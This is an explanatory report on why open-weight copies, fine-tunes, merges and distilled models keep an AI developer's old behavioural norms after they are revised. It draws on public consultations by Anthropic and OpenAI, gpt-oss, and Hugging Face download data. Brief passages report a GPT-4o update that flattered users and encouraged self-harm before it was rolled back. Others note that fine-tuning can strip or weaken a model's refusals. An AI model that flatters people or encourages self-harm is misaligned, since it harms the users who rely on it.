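# Open-weight copies, fine-tunes and distilled models that keep an AI's old norms after they are revised

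## What a released model carries and why it cannot be called back

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the parameters learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all published large language models this way. Other developers keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers, and people use those models through a website, an app or a programming interface. Downloadable models are often called "open source", but the term is usually wrong. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts.

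Every developer has to decide how its model should behave, including what it refuses, how it treats contested questions and whose instructions come first. A standard that a model has learned in training is called a norm. Developers revise their norms, and some have begun to hold public consultations, which ask members of the public what the norms should be. A developer that runs the model itself can give every user the revised version at once. It cannot do this for copies that people have downloaded, or for the descendants of those copies, which are models that others have made from them. What can a consultation change once the developer no longer controls the descendants?

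### Where a model keeps its norms

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. A weight is the strength of the connection between two units, and a large language model has billions of weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open release, describes weights as the numbers that capture what a model has learned.

Language models acquire their values in two stages. In pre-training, the developer trains the network on enormous amounts of text for weeks or months, producing a base model with broad knowledge but no consistent way of behaving. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, and most norms enter at this stage. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on sample questions with good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the training process rewards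 some and penalises others.

Suppose a developer writes in its public document on model behaviour that, when asked who won a disputed election, the model should present both camps' claims at equal length and name no winner. Staff turn this norm into a few hundred training questions about disputed elections, each with an answer that follows it, and perhaps some sets of answers ranked from best to worst. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the model is likely to give answers of that kind. The resulting file contains billions of slightly altered numbers, with no sentence about elections that anyone could find and edit. The same alterations also affect tone, refusals and much else.

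The norm now exists both as a written text and as learned behaviour, and the link between the two can be very direct. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its written constitution for the Claude models in training, to generate synthetic data and to rank responses. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* how Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its own values. Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed that the model had learned the document in training. It was not in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a host places in front of every conversation.

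Developers acknowledge that a model's behaviour can also differ from the text meant to guide it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that the model may not always live up to it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four reasons why the company's models do not fully match the Model Spec, its equivalent document. Training may lag behind changes to the text, may accidentally teach something contrary to it, and can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently somewhere new. The lag is visible in the latest revision, of October 29, 2026, when OpenAI rebuilt the Spec around five values, as described in its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南*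 (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters story.

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested six OpenAI models with 596 short prompts on 225 points of the company's Model Spec. One of the six, GPT-5 Thinking, graded all the answers, including its own. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts and the later GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such questions come up. They attribute part of the difference to real improvement in the newer models and part to changes in the Spec since OpenAI trained the older ones. OpenAI calls the effect of those changes small, but for a model whose weights never change again, it can only grow as revisions accumulate.

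### One norm, from the hosted model to a distilled student

Suppose the developer in the example now holds a public consultation. The participants think the model should instead start with the winner that the electoral authority certified and then describe the dispute. The developer agrees and rewrites its document.

When a developer revises the norms for a hosted model, it can add a line to the system prompt the same afternoon (Lawfare has observed that such prompts can change rapidly) and later train new weights and swap them in. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) counts this among the drawbacks of hosted access, because the model behind an interface can change without notice. The developer can also reverse an update. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and the company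 returned to the previous one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares that episode with OpenAI's release of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which nobody could have reversed.

A downloaded copy is the complete set of weights, identical to the developer's own file on the day of release, and it includes the old election norm. The system prompt and the filters around the hosted model do not come with the weights. A developer may publish a filter alongside them, but whoever runs the model can switch it off. Every copy therefore keeps the norms that the developer trained into the weights, but not those it kept only in its system prompt.

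Once downloaded, the file works without a connection to the developer. Its holder might be a person with a powerful computer, a firm renting machines in a data centre, or a hosting company that serves the model to thousands of customers. Any of them can change the election norm in their own copy with a system prompt or more training, but the developer cannot change it in any of those copies. A hosting company could even move all its customers to the revised version overnight, as the developer did, so copies outside the developer's control are often still under someone else's. According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), holders can keep using a published model and train it further, but they cannot rebuild it on a different mixture of data unless the developer has also released the training data and method.

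**A compressed copy** is the same model in a smaller file. The usual method, quantisation, stores each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits to eight means rounding every weight from one of 65,536 possible values to one of 256. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least 810 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits and 405 at eight, which cuts the minimum hardware from eleven high-end graphics processors to eight. Anyone with the file can do this. The rounding may reduce performance somewhat and may weaken the election norm a little, but it cannot add the new norm, because the process uses no information about what the consultation decided.

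**A fine-tune** is a model made by training existing weights further on new data. If a hospital trains its copy of the released weights, W, to write up medical notes, the result is W + a, where a is the change made by that training. The hospital wasn't trying to change the old norm about elections, which may survive intact or weaken by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, warns that harmless and commonly used training data can weaken a model's safeguards. The hospital could teach its model the revised norm by adding suitable examples, if it knew about the revision and wanted to adopt it.

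Many fine-tuners leave W unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers used with the original weights. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method, the fine-tuner freezes a large table of weights, say 4,096 rows by 4,096 columns, and trains two thin tables of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Multiplying the thin tables together gives a correction of the same shape as the large one. The fine-tuner trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million and can publish the adapter by itself as a small file. But an adapter is a correction to one particular set of weights, so it may not work properly on the developer's revised model. This gives everyone who relies on the adapter a practical reason to keep the old version.

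**A merge** combines the weights of two or more models, usually ones that share an ancestor and so have the same layout. The simplest method is to average the weights, which requires no training. Suppose a law firm has fine-tuned the same release into W + b. Averaging its model with the hospital's, W + a, gives W + (a + b)/2, which halves each fine-tuner's changes but keeps all of W. Behaviour doesn't follow the arithmetic of weights exactly, so this doesn't prove that the election norm survives, but it does show why merging is a poor way to remove a trait that both parents have. The maker of the merge can retrain it, but the hospital and the law firm have no more control over it than the original developer has.

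**A distilled student** inherits its teacher's behaviour without copying its weights. In distillation, a student model trains on a teacher model's written answers or, where the student's maker has enough access, on the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word. If the training set includes the teacher's answers about disputed elections, the student learns to answer in the old style. Only experiments can settle whether any of the norm carries over when the data don't cover elections. Distillation takes few resources. Some researchers have got strong results from as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Solaiman and colleagues mention distilled versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 small enough to run on a personal computer.

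Distillation needs only a teacher's answers, so people can also train students on a model whose weights have never been released. The developer can change the teacher quickly, but a student that has finished training stays the same until its own maker, or someone else who holds its weights, trains it again.

These steps can build on one another, and each model made directly from another is one hop further from the original release. A quantised copy of the merge above is therefore three hops away: fine-tune, merge and quantisation. At each hop, the person best placed to apply the revision is someone new, who is further removed from the developer that held the consultation.

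### Withdrawing a file, revoking permission, changing behaviour

When a developer says it has "pulled" or "retired" an open model, it may mean any of several things, with very different effects on the person asking about the election.

Withdrawing a model means deleting its file from the place where people download it, usually a hub, a platform that hosts and distributes model weights, of which Hugging Face is the largest. Withdrawal makes a model harder to find, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to many casual misusers. It does not affect copies on other sites or on people's own disks. Perrigo (2026) writes in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that once a model is in free circulation, it is almost impossible to trace or destroy every copy. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight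 AI systems* argues that withdrawal is still modestly useful, because halting downloads slows the spread and a developer can get people to stop using the old model sooner by replacing it with a safer one.

Weights usually come with a licence, and a developer might revoke someone's legal permission to use them if the wording allows. A hospital that kept using its model could then be in breach, but the model would answer the election question just as it did the day before. The developer would also have to know that the hospital was using the model. Tse and colleagues note that use restrictions, the licence clauses that forbid stated uses of a model, do not reliably survive when people upload derivatives to the hubs.

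What the user reads changes only when someone alters the weights, or the instructions and filters around them, on the machine where the copy runs. A file of weights cannot fetch its own updates as a phone can, so the developer can publish a revised model but cannot install it on those machines. Tse and colleagues write that updates to open-weight models work only if downstream developers choose to adopt them. They also describe release as a one-way step, since a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

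Deleting a model file, revoking its licence and training a model on the revised norm are separate actions, and none of them brings about the others. A developer can delete a file while its licence still lets every existing holder use it. It can revoke the licence while copies are still available elsewhere. A hospital can train its model on the revised norm without the developer deleting or revoking anything.

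The number to watch for a consultation is its reach, the share of a model family's actual use that follows the revision at a given time. In an invented example, 60% of the questions put to a family go to the developer's own servers, 25% to other companies hosting downloaded copies or descendants, and 15% to models on people's own machines. If the developer's new weights work as intended, reach is 60% on the day it swaps them in. If the other hosts later move half their traffic to the revised version, reach rises to 72.5%. The remaining 27.5% of questions get the old kind of answer until the people who run those models replace or retrain them.

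## The record of public consultations and the models their results reached

Finding out which models a consultation changed requires tracing its results from the participants' answers to the developer's written norms, and then to particular weights. Two developers have published enough detail to do this. Anthropic ran a consultation in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI, and OpenAI reported one on August 27, 2025. About 1,000 people took part in each, and the developer decided what to adopt.

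### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a method called Constitutional AI. In 2023 the constitution was a list of principles written by employees, each an instruction to prefer one kind of response. For each prompt in a large set, a grader model picked which of two responses better fitted a principle, and training made the model more likely to produce responses like the one picked. A different list should therefore produce a different model. The consultation, which Anthropic and CIP called Collective Constitutional AI, tried this with a list from the public.

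For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company, which matched them to the population by age, gender, income and geography but could not match them by race. The team screened out people who had neither read about nor discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced confused and off-topic statements.

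Participants used Polis, an open-source platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. These participants had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. The team supplied 21 statements as examples. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. CIP then removed statements that were duplicate, hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275. For example, it removed the statement that AI should report illegal activity, because new principles would not give the model a way to report it.

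A simple majority vote on the 275 would have favoured whichever camp was larger. Polis sorts participants into groups by how they vote, and here it found two. The team scored each statement by its group-aware consensus (GAC), which multiplies together the shares of the two groups that agree with it:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.72. If 95% and 30% agree, it is 0.285, however large the first group is. The median score was 0.70, so most statements had fairly broad support. Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and the team took the 95 best-scoring public statements because it expected training to work better with a list of similar length. That target, rather than a judgement about how much agreement was enough, set the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement with 90% and 80% support would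 just have missed it.

The team merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which left 75 principles compared with Anthropic's 58, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). About half the concepts overlapped. The public list put more weight on objectivity, showing all sides of a question, and being accessible to people with disabilities. It also described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour. The proposal that AI should be an ordained minister failed for lack of support. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed because the two groups disagreed about them.

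Anthropic then trained two small models, one on each constitution. They shared the same training data, number of training steps and random seeds, so any difference between them should come from the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* reports lower bias for the public model on all nine dimensions of BBQ, a test that asks questions with too little information to answer and checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The difference was especially large for disability, which fits the content of the public list. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge and on mathematics (85.6% for the public model and 85.2% for the other). Human raters slightly preferred Anthropic's version on harmlessness, by a barely statistically significant margin.

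The two models also handled contested questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model declined to answer. But the public model declined to answer political opinion questions more often than the other did. Huang and colleagues attribute both differences to the public's emphasis on objectivity.

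These results show that changing the list of principles changed the model, but not that the model follows any particular principle on the list. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of that, and *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated it. Anthropic's own account, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*, says the team probably made a mistake by using the same prompts for both models, since some of the public's principles may have had no relevant prompts. A principle that the grader never applies will have little effect on the weights, so a norm can be lost between the document and the model even in the laboratory that held the consultation.

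The public model was a research model that Anthropic kept small so that the company could work quickly and cheaply. The Claude models released to users took much less from the consultation. *The Claude 3 Model Family* reports that Anthropic added one principle from it to the constitution for Claude 3, released in March 2024. Under that principle, which Anthropic credits with reducing stereotype bias, the model should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Most of the constitution's other principles were ones Anthropic had published in May 2023. About half the ideas in the public's 75 principles already had a counterpart on Anthropic's list, so the single addition understates how much the two had in common.

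Claude 3 ran on Anthropic's own services and those of Amazon and Google, so the new principle reached customers with the model itself, and Anthropic had no downloaded copies to worry about. Models distilled from an earlier Claude would still have missed the change. The public's contribution was not permanent in the hosted models either, because Anthropic could revise its principles again. In January 2026 it moved from lists of separate rules to a constitution that explains the reasons behind its principles, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026) describes.

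### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI asked people to judge answers, whereas Anthropic had asked them to write rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about what a model should do. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, one from GPT-4o and three that OpenAI had generated to cover a range of realistic opinions. They then gave their reasons and wrote their own criteria for a good answer.

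To compare these rankings with its Model Spec, which participants had not been asked to read, OpenAI gave the Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same four responses by the Spec's rules. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. This figure compares their preferences with one model's reading of the Spec, so it does not measure how many people approve of the Spec. OpenAI also notes that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it applied the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training.

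Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about the limits of acceptable speech: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI tried two ways of revising the Spec's wording to address the gaps. In one, a reasoning model proposed edits and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. Staff then reviewed the proposals and considered risks that the survey could not reveal, such as mass manipulation. OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant.

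One adopted change concerns political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, gives the wording before and after. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new text allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience on the same condition, and adds that this applies whatever the topic. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports a change to the political guidelines.

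The study may have led to another change. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 27, 2025 includes an example request for a paragraph arguing that conversion therapy is outdated and harmful. The model should write it, and a refusal counts as a violation because "pseudo-scientific practices can be critiqued". The example matches one of the three areas where the crowd and the ranker had disagreed.

According to OwnYourAI, OpenAI declined to act in two areas. Many participants wanted the model to write political messages tailored to particular people, but OpenAI rejected this because of the danger of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI was sympathetic but deferred this pending more research and product work. Both limits were still in the October Spec. Under it, the model should refuse to write posts that play on young Britons' economic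 anxieties to stir anti-government feeling, and it should also refuse to write an explicit sex scene.

### What happened to gpt-oss

On August 5, 2025, three weeks before it published the study, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It intended both to follow the Model Spec. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to remove their refusals, and that OpenAI could not add protections or revoke access afterward. OpenAI also cannot apply ordinary improvements, such as a revised norm, to copies that people have already downloaded.

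OpenAI has revised the Spec repeatedly since then. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for users under 18. Its *Model Release Notes* describe another update in August 2026, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* summarises the reorganisation that followed in October. The table gives some of the main dates.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Days after the gpt-oss release |
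|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2025 | Published the gpt-oss weights | 0 |
| August 27, 2025 | Announced changes from the collective alignment study | 22 |
| December 18, 2025 | Added principles for users under 18 | 135 |
| August 18, 2026 | Clarified how models should handle false premises and relationships with teenagers; added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits | 378 |
| October 29, 2026 | Reorganised the Spec around five values and dropped most detailed style guidance | 450 |

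The original gpt-oss files predate all these revisions, but that does not prove the models' behavior conflicts with the new text. The change on political content was a clarification, and gpt-oss may already comply with it. OpenAI's Model Spec of February 12, 2025 included an example of the model writing a persuasive speech for a candidate, so the older norm already permitted much of what the new wording permits. Any difference might appear on subjects the old text did not mention. It named politicians, parties and campaigns, so a model trained on it might be less likely to write a leaflet about a tax or a referendum.

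Anyone with the weights can test this. They could give gpt-oss and a current hosted model the same requests for political writing, some about candidates and some about policies, and count the refusals. The 596 prompts that Guo and Wolfe wrote for the Model Spec would cover a wider range of requests. But a total score would mix the effects of outdated norms and a weaker model, so the tester would need to compare results on the points OpenAI had changed with results on points that had stayed the same.

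Comparing the February and October texts suggests another behaviour to check. Both include a request for a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. The recommended answer in February was a bare refusal, while in October the model was supposed to explain what it could not do and offer to help with a persuasive letter that was not aimed at one person. OpenAI may have trained gpt-oss on a version between these two, and it may have changed the example for reasons unrelated to the survey. Still, old weights could easily retain a habit of curt refusal.

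The principles for teenagers are a harder case because they depend on knowing the user's age. The October Spec has a "system" level of authority for rules that only OpenAI can supply, which OpenAI uses to vary behaviour by age, among other things. OpenAI sends no such rules to a downloaded copy. A school that runs gpt-oss would have to tell the model that its users are under 18, and then either include the new principles in the school's instructions to the model or train the model on them. The gpt-oss model card warns more generally that businesses may need to build their own protections to match those around OpenAI's hosted models.

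Users have asked OpenAI for a second generation of gpt-oss. If OpenAI trained it on the current Spec, switching to it would be a convenient way to adopt the revised norms.

### What outsiders can reuse

A consultation can also reach descendants if the people who make them use its published results, and both developers have published a good deal. OpenAI has dedicated the Model Spec to the public domain under the Creative Commons CC0 licence, so anyone may copy or adapt it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) also announced the release of test prompts and the document's source files. The company put the data from the collective alignment study on Hugging Face. Anthropic and CIP released their participants' anonymised votes and the code that turned them into principles. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) contains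 the full list of principles.

A hospital with its own fine-tune could paste a passage from the Spec into its system prompt in a few minutes. Getting the norm into the weights takes more work, since someone has to write the training examples. The public constitution is already written as instructions to a grader, but Anthropic still found the training difficult. One early model answered "hey" with an apology for its inappropriate and harmful previous responses, because the team had used too much data about avoiding harm and had to adjust the balance. Anthropic doubted that the researchers could have done the training without close help from the people who invented the method. Without that help, a small team using the same 75 principles might well have produced a similarly apologetic model and been unable to fix it.

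OpenAI's survey data are closer to something a fine-tuner could train on directly. Developers commonly train models on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, and a ranking of four responses contains six such pairs. With about 1,000 participants and five to 20 prompts each, the study would have produced 5,000 to 20,000 rankings, or 30,000 to 120,000 pairs.

The survey data record what participants wanted, but OpenAI adopted only part of it. A model trained on the rankings might become more willing to write erotica and tailored political messages, the two things OpenAI declined to allow. Participants also disagreed with one another, so a fine-tuner would have to decide whose rankings to follow. For someone who wants OpenAI's revised norms, the Spec is the better source, and the survey data are useful only for seeing where the public disagreed with it.

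It is hard to tell how much the makers of descendants have used this material. CC0 does not require credit, so a fine-tuner could have trained on the whole Spec without leaving a public trace. Downloads of the survey data are weak evidence, since researchers also download datasets to study them. The best evidence would be documentation that names the source and a test showing that the descendant moved towards the new norm. CIP hoped in 2023 that communities around the world would use such methods to train models suited to their own needs. This would spread consultation, but each community might well reach different norms from the ones the Americans on Polis chose.

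### Consulting before the weights go out

The design of OpenAI's consultation would have allowed the company to hold it before releasing gpt-oss. Participants judged responses that OpenAI had prepared in advance, so the consultation didn't need the model it was meant to influence. Anthropic's didn't either, since its participants finished voting before anyone trained the public model.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had already run pilot studies with around 1,000 people and used early findings in some of the changes it made to the February 2025 Spec. That version came out almost six months before gpt-oss, so the findings could have influenced the model's training. Anyone who has downloaded gpt-oss may therefore have a model that reflects one of OpenAI's public consultations but not the next one.

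A staged release would leave time to apply the results of a consultation before the weights are published. The developer first offers the new model only through its own servers, consults the public, trains the model on the revised norms and checks the result, and only then publishes the weights. For this to work, the earlier stages must withhold the weights. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps during 2019, it started with the smallest version and published the weights each time, so every step put another permanent file into circulation. Hosted access still carries some risk, because people can distil student models from the preview while the consultation is running.

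The developer would probably have to wait several months, a long delay for a company whose competitors release new models every few weeks. Holding gpt-oss back for 22 days would only have moved its release to the day OpenAI announced the changes. OpenAI usually aims to write the Spec zero to three months ahead of its models' behaviour, which roughly indicates how long training takes to catch up. At Anthropic, about five months passed between the press coverage of its consultation in October 2023 and the release of Claude 3 with the added principle, although the company may have been waiting for its next model. A developer starting from scratch would also need time to recruit people and analyse their answers.

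Waiting also cannot help with problems nobody has noticed yet. OpenAI lists public complaints, new products and new capabilities among the usual reasons for revising the Spec, and most of these arise after release. If gpt-oss had come out in September 2025 with every change from the survey, it would still have lacked the principles for teenagers that came in December.

Early consultation is most valuable for the norms that are hardest to change afterwards. OpenAI's Spec sorts its rules by who may override them. Many are defaults, such as tone or level of detail, which a user or a business can change with an instruction. If a default turns out to be wrong, whoever runs a downloaded copy can often correct it in the system prompt. But OpenAI trains its models to follow the top-level rules whatever the instructions say, so a host who disagrees with one of them, or wants a newer version of it,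 may have to retrain the model. The rule that OpenAI clarified after the survey, against manipulating people's political views, was at this top level in February 2025.

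## Counts of descendants and of how long old models stay in use

A revision's failure to reach older models matters more when people still use those models heavily. Most of the public evidence comes from Hugging Face, which records how often people download each model and which existing model its uploader says it was derived from.

### How many descendants there are

Alibaba's Qwen models have the most descendants on the hub. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Its August report put the number at 151,448, growing by 180 to 210 a day, according to an extract published by Constellation Research. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026) gives a total of more than 170,000 by the end of November, which is roughly consistent with that daily rate.

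The August report counted 82,506 descendants of Google's models. It put Qwen's total at 2.6 times Meta's, which gives Meta about 58,000. In a statement to Fortune (2026), Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 for Qwen, roughly double the count on the hub. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* notes that Alibaba also runs its own distribution platform, ModelScope. Models there may explain part of the gap.

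Many of these descendants are compressed copies. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) lists 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on one's own computer. The Qwen team published 54 of them. If Hugging Face's total includes all these conversions, they make up nearly a fifth of it.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts more narrowly. It follows about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT and identifies descendants by the "base model" tag, where uploaders name the parent model. It excludes GGUF files and similar re-uploads, as well as descendants with five downloads or fewer, but spam still distorted its figures for June 2024. It reports each developer's share of new descendants, which is more useful for tracking changes in whose models people choose to build on than for estimating how many descendants exist.

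Neither count includes the hospital's fine-tune from the earlier example unless the hospital uploads it. Distilled models are also hard to assign to a parent. DeepSeek made one student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, by training a Qwen model on answers from its own R1. The base model tag is meant for the model whose weights the student started from, here Qwen, rather than for the teacher. By May 2026 this student had 24.7 million downloads, almost as many as R1's 24.8 million. Anyone tracing R1's norms through the tags could miss it.

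Most descendants get very little use. Of the 2.96 million models on the hub, 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's account of the August report, *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026). About 44,000 repositories, or 1.5%, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. In March, Hugging Face reported that only about half of its models had fewer than 200 downloads. Lifetime downloads cannot fall, and the half-million models added this year are too few to explain the jump, so the two reports must use different counting methods. Both still show highly concentrated use, with the top 200 models receiving 49.6% of downloads in the March report.

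This concentration helps a developer that wants to spread a revision, because it could persuade the makers of a few popular descendants and ignore most of the 150,000. Many of those makers are individuals or small groups. Hugging Face estimates that developers without an institution behind them accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. They often publish compressed or adapted versions of other people's models. One such account, Unsloth, publishes builds that are ready for fine-tuning, and only Qwen and Google have more descendants. Someone who fine-tunes Unsloth's build of a Qwen model gets it from Unsloth rather than directly from Alibaba, and will probably get a revised version only after Unsloth has converted it.

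### Working out ancestry that nobody declared

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that the base model tag is optional and nobody verifies it. An uploader can leave it blank, name the wrong parent or re-upload someone else's model without saying where it came from.

Researchers can infer a model's ancestry from the model itself in several ways. If they have the weights of two models, they can measure the distance between them, since a fine-tune's weights usually stay close to its parent's. A method called MoTHer builds family trees from these distances and uses the distribution of the weights to judge which model came first. Other methods compare only the models' outputs, so they also work on models available only through an interface. These methods can show that two models are related, but not which one descends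 from the other.

Ogawa and colleagues wanted the direction as well, without needing the weights. Their method, TRACE-Edge, uses the probability that a model gives to each token (a word or part of one) in a text that the tester supplies. Fine-tuning on a kind of text makes that text more probable, and a model fine-tuned again tends to keep much of the gain. For each kind of text, the method compares two models, f and m:

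δ(f → m) = average over the test texts of [log-probability per token under m − log-probability per token under f]

Suppose someone trains a base model on medical notes to get model M, then trains M on contracts to get model L. δ is high for both medical notes and contracts from the base model to L, but only for contracts from M to L. A parent should differ from its child by one round of training, so M is a better candidate than the base model for L's parent. δ for contracts is negative from L to M, which suggests that M did not come from L. TRACE-Edge scores every possible parent-child pair this way and chooses the family tree with the highest total score.

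Ogawa and colleagues tested the method on 25 small family trees of models that they built. When they used the actual training examples as test texts, it identified the right parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing in a tree of seven models. These conditions were favourable because the team knew which model was the original ancestor and what kinds of training had taken place, had every model in the tree, and left out merges. An auditor on the hub could not count on any of this. If errors are independent, accuracy would also fall from 74% for tracing a model back one generation to 55% for two. That may be good enough to suggest where one suspicious model came from, but a census of undeclared descendants would contain many mistakes.

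### Which old models people still download

Hugging Face's August report listed the 25 models with the most downloads in 2026. None came out in 2026, and 13 were dated 2022. Some of those 13 may be older, because AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025) dates the start of model tracking on the hub to March 2022.

This is only weak evidence that old norms last for years. One model on the list, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. It converts text into lists of numbers so that search software can compare passages, and it cannot refuse a request or describe a disputed election. ChatGPT did not appear until the end of November 2022, so few models from 2022 had much training in how to answer people. Small models like all-MiniLM-L6-v2 dominate the hub's figures, with those under a billion parameters accounting for 83% of all-time downloads among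 models of known size.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand) is more informative because it covers only models that generate text. In its snapshot of May 23, 2026, the most downloaded model with seven to nine billion parameters was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from July 2024, with 152.4 million downloads. Llama-2-7b, a year older, was still in the top ten with 31.2 million. These are lifetime totals, so most of the downloads could date from when each model was new. For 2025 alone, Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2, both released in 2024. They stopped counting a year after each release, so the full figure for 2025 would be higher.

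These two sources disagree about total downloads. Lambert and Brand count 476 million downloads for all of Meta's Llama models by March 2026, fewer than Praas and colleagues counted for two generations in one year. Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from their older data, which may explain some of the difference. The ranking of models is probably more reliable than any single total.

Their snapshot also allows a rough test of what happens when a developer publishes an updated version of an open model, as it would after revising the model's norms.

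| Earlier version | Downloads (millions) | Updated version | Downloads (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 58.7 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.3 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 44.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.5 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 5.2 |

All four updates have fewer downloads than the versions they were meant to improve on, and both DeepSeek updates have about a third as many as the originals. The earlier versions had been out only a few months longer. But R1 was famous when it came out, and much of its total may come from its first weeks, before the update existed. People may also have skipped an update and taken the next model. DeepSeek's later V3.2 has 16 million downloads, nearly as many as the original V3. To learn which version people choose once both are available, one would have to compare their downloads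 over the same months.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which predate every revision of the Model Spec since August 2025, also remain popular. Lambert and Brand count 79 million downloads of OpenAI's models by about March 2026, and 106 million of the two gpt-oss models in their May snapshot. If the two figures are comparable, gpt-oss gained about 27 million downloads in two to three months, roughly the same pace as in the months after its release.

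Lambert and Brand also adjust for a model's size and age by dividing its downloads since release by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. On this measure, the larger gpt-oss model scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months, so it kept its lead over its peers. MiniMax M2.1, a Chinese model, fell from 4.2 after a week to 0.8 after three months. Which norms persist may therefore depend on which releases happen to become standard tools.

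In Lambert and Brand's data, a download is any request for a model's file. Developers' automated tests may inflate a small model's count by fetching it repeatedly. A company can also download a model once and serve it to millions of people for years. Lambert and Brand find that the available measures of use follow similar trends despite these problems. This supports using downloads to compare Qwen with Llama, but gives less support for using them to estimate the age of the models in use. A copy installed in 2024 and run every day since adds nothing to the downloads for 2026, and a revision is likely to miss such a copy.

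### How quickly people move to a newer model

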